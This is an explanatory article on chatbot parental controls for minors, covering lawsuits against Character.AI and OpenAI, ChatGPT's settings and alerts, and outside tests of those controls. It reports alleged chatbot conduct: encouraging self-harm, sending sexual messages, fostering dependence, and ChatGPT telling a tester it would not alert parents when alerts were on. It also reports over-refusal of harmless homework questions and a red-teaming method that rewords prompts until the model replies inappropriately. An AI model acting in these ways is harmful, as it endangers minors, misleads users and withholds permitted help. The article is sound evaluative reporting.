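# Parental controls for chatbots as a safeguard for minors

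## Why did chatbot companies introduce parental controls?

Parental controls are settings and reports that let a parent limit, or learn something about, a minor's use of a product. Makers of televisions, game consoles and phones have offered them for years, but chatbot companies added them later. Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters, most of which other users created, introduced a weekly report for parents in March 2025. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. By then, both companies faced lawsuits from families who blamed the chatbots for serious harm to their children, including deaths by suicide.

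Some protections work without a parent doing anything. Built-in safeguards are limits on the chatbot's own behaviour, such as refusing a sexual conversation or referring a user in crisis to a helpline. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed birthday to an identity check, and a company needs some form of it to treat teenagers differently from adults. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, includes both. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the type of question they ask, and moves likely minors to a version with stricter limits. Quiet hours and safety notifications, by contrast, work only if both parent and teenager opt in. In ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026), Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the aim was to "make sure that this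 is safe, even if you don't use parental controls".

A year earlier, parental controls and built-in protections were less clearly separated. Chan (2025) explained in *One Tech Tip* that when OpenAI launched its controls, linking a parent's account to a teenager's also switched on extra content filters. A teenager whose parent never linked an account therefore missed that built-in protection too.

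### What minors use chatbots for, and the harms alleged

About 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI companion, a chatbot built or used for ongoing social or emotional conversation, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Roughly half use one regularly. Both figures come from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that studies children's media. The 72% includes teenagers who tried one and stopped, so it is a poor measure of how many rely on a chatbot for support.

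Teenagers also use chatbots for schoolwork and questions about daily life. How common each use is depends on the product. NPR reported on a study by Aura, which sells online-safety software to families, that found sexual or romantic roleplay was three times as common as homework help. That ratio probably reflects companion services more than general assistants such as ChatGPT, and Aura has a commercial interest in parents being worried.

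The most serious harm that families allege is encouragement of self-harm, and there is some evidence for it outside the courts. In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them against a risky activity but then gave them detailed, personalised plans for it, according to ABC News. Families also complain of sexual content. In 2025, the families of girls aged 12 to 14 filed three further suits against Character.AI and Google, alleging sexually abusive material and a design that fosters emotional dependency, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

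Dependence is harder to measure. Nolan cites experts who say that chatbots encourage a bond through their human-like manner, their capacity for very long conversations and their memory for personal details. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people. Time spent is easy to count but hard to interpret. An OpenAI study found that heavy users reported worse effects on their emotional well-being, but the same correlation would appear if unhappy people used chatbots more.

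### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed the first of the three main lawsuits in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14, after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots. She sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Garcia argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused her son's breakdown and death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

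According to Garcia, the main safeguard missing was a warning. Roth (2024), in *Character.AI and Google sued after chatbot-obsessed teen's death*, summarised her claim that Character.AI's founders advertised a dangerous product as safe for children without warning them or their parents of the risks.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected its chatbot's output as free speech. It compared the case to a 1980s suit in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment claims go forward. She was not prepared to rule that the output, which she called "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model), was protected speech, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. No later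 ruling in the case resolved that question. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this suit and several other families' suits. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability.

Character.AI may not last much longer in its present form. In October 2026 it entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised process in which it is seeking a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

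### The Texas families' suit

On 9 December 2024, two Texas mothers, using initials to protect their children, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court. A.F. sued for her son J.F., then 17, and A.R. for her daughter B.R., then 11. A.F. later attached the complaint to her Senate testimony (A.F., 2025, *Testimony of A.F.*). The mothers allege that chatbot characters encouraged J.F., who is autistic, to harm himself, sent him sexualised messages, turned him against his family and presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. They also allege that B.R. started using the app at nine, presumably by registering with a false age, and was exposed to sexualised conversations on it for almost two years.

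Their list of missing safeguards is more relevant to parental controls than Garcia's. They say that Character.AI did nothing to check the ages users entered, and that until July 2024 the app was rated for children 12 and older. The company did not tell A.R. that it was collecting her daughter's data or ask for A.R.'s consent. Parents also had almost no way to find out what was happening, because chat histories were hard to download. A.F. searched her son's texts and emails first, and learned about the app only because he was urging a sibling to install it.

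A.F. told senators that her son already had screen-time limits, parental controls on his devices and no access to social media. Such tools can block an app or limit its use, but they do not alert a parent when an app rated suitable for children produces sexual messages. The mothers asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the company fixed the app's defects, rather than to require better parental controls. Their lawyers noted that J.F. could still reach it at school or on someone else's device.

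According to A.F., Character.AI responded by forcing the family into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, and then declined to take part. She said the company relied on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. The January 2026 settlement in principle also covers Texas families, so no jury has weighed these allegations either.

### Raine v. OpenAI

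Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), his parents allege that within months ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, affirmed his darkest thoughts, given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. They blame design choices in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT: persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with the user.

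Their most pointed claim, reported by Fortune (2025), is that OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations were but did not end them. If that is right, OpenAI could detect the danger but had no rule for acting on it. Adam's parents could not step in because they could not see the conversations.

The Raines asked for eight measures. One would require parental consent and parental controls for every minor user, and another would require a report to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. The rest include age verification, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, refusals that users cannot get around, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for Adam's death and has pointed to its work with mental health professionals. On the day the parents sued, it also published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve,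 according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined the case with other suits over ChatGPT for shared pretrial work, despite one plaintiffs' lawyer's objection. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) put the number of cases at 13, while other counts are 12. Most of the people in these cases were adults. Of the eight suits described in the motion for coordination, only Raine and Lacey, which concerns a 17-year-old, involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's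 *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still pressing their claims in San Francisco at the start of December. OpenAI's liability had not been decided.

### The order of events

On 25 March 2025, Character.AI launched Parental Insights, a weekly email showing how long a teenager used the service and which characters they talked to. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* placed the announcement in the context of the Garcia and Texas lawsuits. OpenAI introduced its controls in September 2025, the same month that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven chatbot providers, including OpenAI and Character.AI. Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that the FTC demanded details of how the companies build, test, profit from and safeguard their systems.

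On 16 September a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on harm from chatbots. The witnesses were Garcia, Matthew Raine, A.F. (appearing as Jane Doe), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). A.F. asked for safety testing, independent certification before release and clear liability. The technology companies declined to attend. FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence* reports that, just before the hearing, OpenAI pledged to detect underage users and to let parents set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT. The company released its parental controls on 29 September.

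| Date | Lawsuits and government action | Product announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia's suit | Character.AI guardrails for minors |
| 9 December 2024 | Texas families' suit | |
| 25 March 2025 | | Parental Insights |
| May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine suit | OpenAI post on planned safeguards |
| September 2025 | FTC inquiry; Senate hearing on the 16th | OpenAI pledge before the hearing; ChatGPT parental controls on the 29th |
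| October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI settlement in principle; ChatGPT cases joined | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| 18 August 2026 | | ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

Parental Insights arrived five months after Garcia sued. OpenAI's controls arrived 34 days after the Raines sued and 13 days after the hearing. Neither company offered parents such tools until a family had sued it. Pressure from lawsuits, regulators and the press very likely affected at least when the controls appeared.

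It is unclear from the dates when the companies began this work. The Texas families' lawyers say Character.AI's guardrails were a reaction to the publicity around Garcia's suit, but they date the launch to 22 October 2024, the same day as the suit. A company can hardly design and test such measures in a day, so either the work was already under way or Character.AI knew the suit was coming. The same two explanations are possible for OpenAI's post on the day of the Raine filing. Some of the work on OpenAI's September controls may also have predated the suit, since they involved account linking and a team of human reviewers.

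Motive is even harder to establish from the timing of events. Fear of juries or regulators, a wish to keep parents' goodwill and sincere concern for teenagers would all produce much the same sequence, and a company may have all of these motives at once. Nolan similarly notes that Character.AI's later changes, which the company says improve safety, may also protect it from further legal action. Internal documents would be better evidence, but the settlement means that no trial in these cases will make Character.AI's documents public.

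The controls did not end the litigation, and they may have changed what it is about. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, including to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In the October complaints, the states also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent and note that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. The states are suing partly over whether the protections OpenAI advertises work, whereas the Raines had sued over missing protections.

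## What can a parent see, change and be told?

Character.AI's Parental Insights reports how much a teenager uses the service but gives the parent nothing to adjust. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, a parent can adjust 11 settings and may receive an alert in an emergency, but gets no regular report on how the teenager uses it. Neither tool shows parents the teenager's conversations.

### Parental Insights

When Character.AI launched Parental Insights in March 2025, a user under 18 had to turn it on in the account settings and enter a parent's email address. *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (Waters, 2025) noted that the parent did not need a Character.AI account. Each week the parent received an email giving the teenager's average daily time on the website and app, the characters they used most, and the time they spent with each. The email did not include anything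 from the chats. The teenager could later ask to stop the reports, but the parent had to confirm the request.

Erin Teague, then Character.AI's chief product officer, told Axios that the aim was to encourage open dialogue between parents and children. The report gave parents something to ask about, such as a teenager spending three hours a day with one character. But they could not tell from that figure alone whether the teenager was writing a fantasy story or confiding in the character.

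The tool has since shrunk, and so has the service it reports on. Since 25 November 2025, users under 18 have not been able to hold open-ended chats with characters, although they can still make videos, stories and streams with them, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. By August 2026 the report covered screen time only. k-ID, the company that runs the parent connection, reproduces Character.AI's current instructions:

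1. The teenager opens "Parental insights" in the settings and enters an adult's email address.
2. The adult follows a link in the email and proves that they are an adult. An unanswered invitation expires after 14 days.
3. The adult sees daily totals of screen time on a dashboard called Family Connect and receives a weekly digest.

The adult no longer learns which characters the teenager uses, and cannot set a time limit. Character.AI records screen time from the day the teenager opens the account, so a parent who links late can still see the earlier history. But the teenager can now disconnect without the adult's agreement, and the adult only receives a notice. Dropping the list of characters matters less now that teenagers cannot chat freely, though it would have mattered a good deal when the conversations described in the lawsuits took place.

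The future of Character.AI's Parental Insights depends on the sale of the platform, since a new owner could keep, change or drop the tool. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that they could still use all its services for now, but that it would wind the platform down if no bid allowed it to continue. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still faced a court hearing in December and opposition from state regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

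### Linking a ChatGPT account

To set up ChatGPT's parental controls, either the parent or the teenager sends the other an invitation by email or text message. Nothing changes until the other person accepts. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so two separated parents cannot both receive alerts through their own accounts. These rules come from OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as of 22 November 2026. OpenAI's instructions include no step for the adult to prove their age or relationship to the teenager. Character.AI does check that the person is an adult.

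Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time without the other's consent. If the teenager does so, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts.

The link also ends when OpenAI concludes that the teenager has turned 18, and the parent and teenager are both notified. If OpenAI is wrong, the parent cannot correct the mistake, because only the teenager can complete the age check that keeps the protections in place, according to OpenAI's advice to parents.

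### The settings and their defaults

While the accounts are linked, the teenager can see these settings but cannot change them.

| Setting | What it does | Default on 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Adds limits on graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Reference saved memories | Lets ChatGPT use what it has saved about the teenager to personalise replies | On where available; may be off in some regions |
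| Voice Mode | Lets the teenager talk to ChatGPT aloud | On |
| Image generation | Lets the teenager create and edit images | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models | On |
| Health | Lets the teenager connect sources of health data | On where available |
| Codex network access | Lets code run by ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's productivity agent, connect to online services | On |
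| Cloud browser | Lets ChatGPT Work visit public websites | On |
| Study Mode | Starts new chats in a mode that guides the teenager towards an answer | Off |
| Study Hours | Starts new chats in Study Mode at set times | Off |
| Quiet Hours | Blocks ChatGPT at set times | Off |

A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing gets the content limits and the alerts. Every optional feature stays available wherever OpenAI offers it, and the teenager can use ChatGPT at any time.

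Memory is probably the most important default setting for a parent worried about emotional dependence. In Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called memory one of "the most attachment-driving design features" of ChatGPT. He reasoned that a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them. Parents have been able to turn memory off since the controls launched, but they have to know that it matters.

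Published accounts conflict on whether OpenAI trains its models on linked teenagers' conversations by default. OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed the default as off at the start of August 2026. Engadget's guide listed it as on in early September, and so did OpenAI in late October. The 22 November version of the help page still listed it as on, so a parent who objects must switch it off. OpenAI may have changed the default after the August version, or that version may have been wrong. A sample screen in the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), also shows model training on, but it shows image generation off, so it may illustrate one family's choices rather than the defaults. Parents control this setting on a linked account, so a teenager who wants to opt out has to ask them.

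Quiet Hours is the only setting that keeps a teenager off ChatGPT altogether. A parent picks a start and an end time, and can set more than one block, an option added sometime between August and late October. The setting doesn't limit total daily use, so a teenager with Quiet Hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. could still spend the whole evening on ChatGPT.

Study Mode is a much weaker restriction. It controls only how a new conversation in the main part of ChatGPT begins, and does not apply to custom versions of the chatbot (GPTs) or to conversations inside Projects. Other settings are also narrower than their names suggest. Turning Health off disconnects and deletes the synced health data, but the teenager can still ask ChatGPT about health. Turning off "Reduce sensitive content" removes only that safeguard and leaves the other protections for teenagers on. A change to a setting may also affect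 only new conversations, so old ones can continue under the previous setting.

### How an alert reaches a parent

Safety notifications are on by default once the accounts are linked, though it can take a few hours before OpenAI is able to send one. For a self-harm concern, the process has three stages:

1. Automated systems scan what the teenager writes for signs of a serious risk.
2. A small team of trained reviewers looks at what the systems have flagged and decides whether there are signs of acute distress.
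3. If the reviewers think so, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or a notification on their phone.

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the message that raised the concern. An hour is a long time in an emergency, and OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. Human review presumably accounts for part of the delay, but it should also spare parents some false alarms. At launch, OpenAI accepted that parents would still get some false alarms and argued that an unnecessary alert was better than none.

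Jonas also said that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is notified. By November, OpenAI described this review more narrowly, saying that trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before it alerts parents, but that alerts about violence may follow a different process.

The message briefly describes the type of concern, says whether OpenAI has ended a conversation or suspended or closed the account, and may point to sources of support. It does not include the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff cannot supply a transcript, so a parent might learn that reviewers saw a serious self-harm concern but not what their child wrote. OpenAI withholds the conversation to protect the teenager's privacy, a choice that critics and supporters of the controls still dispute. The company advises parents to ask the teenager about their immediate safety,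 listen without judgment, and call the emergency services if anyone is in immediate danger.

When the controls launched, OpenAI was working out when it would contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. The current help page does not say that OpenAI will do this.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI's first alerts to parents covered only self-harm. On 13 July 2026 it also began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It announced this in an update to its launch post, which also appears in the Swedish version, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). The company said it did not intend the new alerts to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, or general anger. In the same update, it said parents could now turn on Study Mode from the parental controls.

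ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August, along with Study Hours, which either a parent or a teenager can schedule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also announced alerts related to eating disorders. Testers at Common Sense Media received one around September, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (2026). The alerts cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

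By 22 November OpenAI was gradually introducing two more notices. One tells a parent that ChatGPT has ended a conversation over a serious concern about violence or harm to others, and the other that it has temporarily suspended the account for the same reason. These notices could reach a parent before a permanent ban, which comes late in a problem.

ChatGPT for Teens itself applies the limits on sensitive content and adds reminders to take breaks. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can suggest Study Mode. It also reminds them not to upload private or sensitive images.

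### How age prediction works

Since January 2026, OpenAI has used age prediction to find teenagers who don't give their real age when they sign up. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the factors its model considers, which include how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. The model can also consider the general topics a user discusses, according to OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

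If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user registered as an adult and has been using the adult version. The company says it also does this when it is unsure of the user's age. The user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can ignore both and carry on with the teen protections in place. To return to the adult version, the user must verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some cases, both. Persona deletes these within seven days and passes OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

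The model's mistakes are harder to correct when it takes a teenager for an adult than when it takes an adult for a teenager. The adult will notice the restrictions and has a reason to complain. The teenager may not notice the mistake, or may welcome it, and a parent without a linked account cannot find out about it from OpenAI. The January announcement gave no figure for how often either mistake occurs.

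### One teenager, three accounts

If a 15-year-old writes something to ChatGPT that suggests a serious risk of self-harm, what happens next depends on which account she is using.

In the first case, the daughter's account is linked to her mother's. Her mother has set Quiet Hours, which block the account from 10 p.m., and left the other settings alone. ChatGPT for Teens applies its limits to the conversation. If the automated systems flag the message and a reviewer agrees that it is serious, her mother should receive an alert, perhaps by the time Quiet Hours begin. The alert will not include what her daughter wrote.

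In the second case, she gave her real age when she signed up but never linked the account. The content limits and the rules on romantic language are the same, and ChatGPT should still refer her to sources of help. Her mother receives nothing, and no parent has set Quiet Hours. She is still better off than she would have been in September 2025, when only linked accounts got the extra content filters.

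In the third case, she registered as an adult. She has the adult version of ChatGPT, with the safeguards that apply to everyone, unless age prediction identifies her as a likely minor. Adults can choose a Trusted Contact for OpenAI to notify of a serious concern about suicide, but the feature is optional and officially closed to a 15-year-old.

| Protection | Linked teen account | Unlinked teen account | Account registered as an adult |
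|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for all users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra limits on sensitive content | Yes, unless the parent turns them off | Yes | Only if age prediction moves the account |
| Break reminders and limits on romantic language | Yes | Yes | Only if age prediction moves the account |
| Settings that a parent controls | Yes | No | No |
| Quiet Hours set by a parent | If the parent sets them | No | No |
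| Alerts to a parent | Yes, by default | No | No |

Age prediction can move the girl from the third case to the second, but not to the first, which requires an invitation and an acceptance. If it works as intended, a teenager who lied about her age will get a more cautious chatbot, but her mother will still not hear about an emergency.

### What Meta and Google offer

A parent who supervises a teenager on Instagram or Messenger can see up to ten topics that the teenager raised with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, in the past seven days, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. The teenager can see the same list. Like OpenAI and Character.AI, Meta does not show parents the messages, and its topics are broad. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health and substance use, so a question about a sprained ankle and one about depression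 could produce the same entry. A parent would still learn more from this list than from Character.AI's screen-time totals, and ChatGPT offers no equivalent. Meta also lets parents limit the total time a teenager spends on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger, but the limit applies to the whole app, not just the chatbot.

Google's main addition, made when it opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, was to let parents block access through Family Link, its app for supervising children's accounts and devices. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a long stretch of Quiet Hours, which a teenager can end by unlinking the account. Character.AI gives parents no way to block the service.

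## How easily are the controls bypassed, and do the alerts work?

Outside testers easily got around both companies' controls. They also found that OpenAI's alerts often failed to arrive, although OpenAI disputes how the largest test measured this.

A parental control can fail in three ways. It can be absent, because no parent has linked an account or because the company does not offer that protection. A teenager can evade it, for instance with a second account. Or it can be switched on and not work, even when nobody is trying to evade it. A broken alert is especially hard for a parent to spot, because a working system also sends no alerts when nothing is wrong.

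### Futurism's test of Parental Insights

The news site Futurism tested Character.AI's parental controls with a decoy teenager's account within days of their launch in March 2025, as Harrison Dupré described in *Character.AI’s New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass*. The parent received an email when the "teenager" switched the reports off, as Character.AI had promised, but got no immediate notice when the "teenager" signed out and opened a new account without the reports. Opening that account took little more than a working email address, and Character.AI relied on users to give their real age. The company declined to comment.

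This trial was small and tested a version that Character.AI has since changed. A parent might also have noticed the evasion later, because a weekly report showing that a teenager had suddenly stopped using the service would lead some parents to ask why.

Harrison Dupré also noted that users had described sexual overtures from bots based on innocent cartoon characters, so even an accurate report could falsely reassure a parent.

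### Early tests of ChatGPT's controls

OpenAI's controls had a similar weakness when they launched that September. Experts told Consumer Reports that a child could escape them by opening another account or using ChatGPT without logging in. Because the controls apply to an account, not to a person or a device, a teenager can use a second account without triggering the alert that parents get when the first is unlinked.

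The Family Online Safety Institute, an advocacy group, tested the controls in November 2025. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* used a simulated teenager's account and reported problems with age assurance, late enforcement, risky content and in-chat purchases. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026), the group concluded that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content". These complaints correspond closely to three kinds of failure, in which a control is absent, a teenager evades it or it does not work.

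A test of a single simulated account can show that a weakness exists, but not how often teenagers run into it. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) pointed out that the test also came before ChatGPT for Teens and is little evidence of how the current product performs. When OpenAI launched the controls, it conceded that someone determined could get around its guardrails.

### The University of Texas study

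In January 2026, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tried to measure how often the controls worked, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. They first had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write prompts in a child's voice. An automated process sent each prompt to OpenAI's model and kept rewording it until the model gave an inappropriate reply or 15 rewordings had failed. Trained testers then entered selected prompts into the ordinary ChatGPT website from a child's account with parental controls on, and watched the linked parent's inbox for alerts.

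The prompts covered seven risks: physical harm, pornography, invasion of privacy, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. The team used four measures:

- **Notification rate:** the share of sessions that led to an alert.
- **Leak-through rate:** the share of sessions in which ChatGPT gave an inappropriate reply.
- **Overblocking rate:** the share of harmless educational prompts that ChatGPT refused or heavily restricted.
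- **Intervention rate:** the share of sessions in which the child saw a warning or a safer version of the answer.

Parents received no alerts about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware. Alerts about physical harm, pornography and health arrived only some of the time, most often for physical harm. In two examples, the alert came four minutes after a question about a firecracker for a science project and 12 minutes after one about what medicine a friend might be taking.

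Four categories produced no alerts, mostly because OpenAI offered alerts only for self-harm at the time. It had not promised to tell parents about fraud or malware. The firecracker alert is harder to explain. Either OpenAI's systems were flagging more than the company had described, or this was a false alarm.

ChatGPT rarely gave inappropriate replies, and gave them less often than two older OpenAI models. But it refused harmless school questions about anatomy, about historical texts that quoted slurs and about how to avoid being hacked. Parents did not hear about these refusals. A teenager who cannot get help with biology homework may have a reason to look for an account without the controls.

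The results are better evidence of where the controls can fail than of how often they fail for real children. The automated process searched for prompts that would produce bad replies, and no child development specialist checked whether the prompts sounded like a child's. Another OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5, judged most of the replies, and it may miss the same problems as the product under test. The team reduced that risk by having people check every reply ChatGPT 5 marked as inappropriate and a tenth of those it passed.

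### The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment

The largest of the tests is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August 2026, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Most of the accounts gave ages from 13 to 17. Some were free and some paid, and some had a linked parent.

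The testers found that several of ChatGPT's built-in safeguards worked. It refused explicit romantic and sexual roleplay, and it generally did not give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating. It was much less reliable at recognising that a teenager needed help and at making sure an adult found out. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

The Youth AI Safety Institute and its parent organisation, Common Sense Media, both take money from the industry they assess. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) says that the institute's funders include makers of products it evaluates, and that it keeps full editorial independence. OpenAI's charitable foundation supports the institute, according to OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*. Common Sense Media also advised OpenAI on the original parental controls,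 as Consumer Reports noted. These ties would more plausibly make the institute lenient towards OpenAI than harsh, but other technology companies also fund Common Sense Media, so the possible conflicts of interest do not all favour OpenAI.

### No alerts on new accounts

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent before starting a conversation. They played four teenagers, each in a crisis involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit about the danger from the first few exchanges.

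No parent received an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour. The institute says that when its testers disclosed the same kind of crisis to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent got a phone call within 15 minutes.

On one linked account, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact parents, even though alerts were on. A teenager who later learned that a parent had received an alert could reasonably feel deceived.

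### Four alerts in weeks of testing

Before the launch, testers ran wider tests of how ChatGPT responds to mental health crises. Over several weeks, they sent 990 prompts from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it.

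After the launch, testers used a different 13-year-old's account and sent 450 prompts, of which 251 warranted a crisis resource. The parent again received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. OpenAI had not switched on its eating disorder alerts until 10 September, more than three weeks after announcing them. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation or was repeated as the testers continued to raise the same dangers.

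It is tempting to divide four alerts by the 792 prompts that called for a crisis resource and conclude that the system works 0.5% of the time. That would be misleading for several reasons:

- OpenAI does not promise an alert for every worrying message. One alert could reasonably cover a long conversation, or several about the same danger.
- The prompts came from only two accounts, so they were not 792 separate chances to warn a parent.
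- A message can call for a helpline number without being serious enough for an alert. Some prompts concerned conditions, such as mania, for which OpenAI does not advertise alerts at all.

A better test of the alerts is whether a parent hears about each new crisis, and how soon. By that standard, a three-day delay is a serious failure even though an alert eventually arrived.

The institute suspects that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account has built up rather than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT for months of homework might not trigger an alert the first time they disclosed a crisis. But the testers did not isolate the effect of an account's history, because the accounts that produced alerts were also paid and had been in use for much longer, while the new ones were free. The quick alerts in the Texas study are also inconclusive,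 since that team used a dedicated child's account for repeated risky conversations.

### The dispute over linking time

OpenAI objects that many of the new accounts were not ready to send alerts. When it reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told the institute that a parent's and teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It then added the delay to a help page. The company said in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded before activation".

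The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, responded in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts.

OpenAI's objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it. Alerts had not started yet on accounts linked for less than three hours, so only "several" accounts, rather than more than a dozen, provide evidence that active alerts failed. Still, the conversations on those several accounts were explicit enough that even a few missed alerts matter.

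A parent who links accounts because they are already worried may assume that alerts work at once, and OpenAI's help page did not mention the delay when the institute ran its tests. The testers' early disclosures did not trigger alerts later, which suggests that OpenAI does not review what a teenager wrote while the link was becoming active.

### Time limits, homework and breaks

Quiet Hours blocked ChatGPT at the times a parent had set. But the block relied on a setting on the teenager's device, so a teenager could get back in by changing that setting. OpenAI could prevent this by enforcing the parent's schedule on its own servers.

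Study Hours were easier to escape, because a teenager could leave Study Mode from within the chat. ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that it had deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. The control is weak but not broken, because OpenAI had not promised to lock teenagers into Study Mode.

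The new homework reminders made little difference. With Study Mode off, a reminder appeared in 91% of 80 runs, but ChatGPT still completed the assignment in every run. Before the launch, it completed the assignment about 80% of the time.

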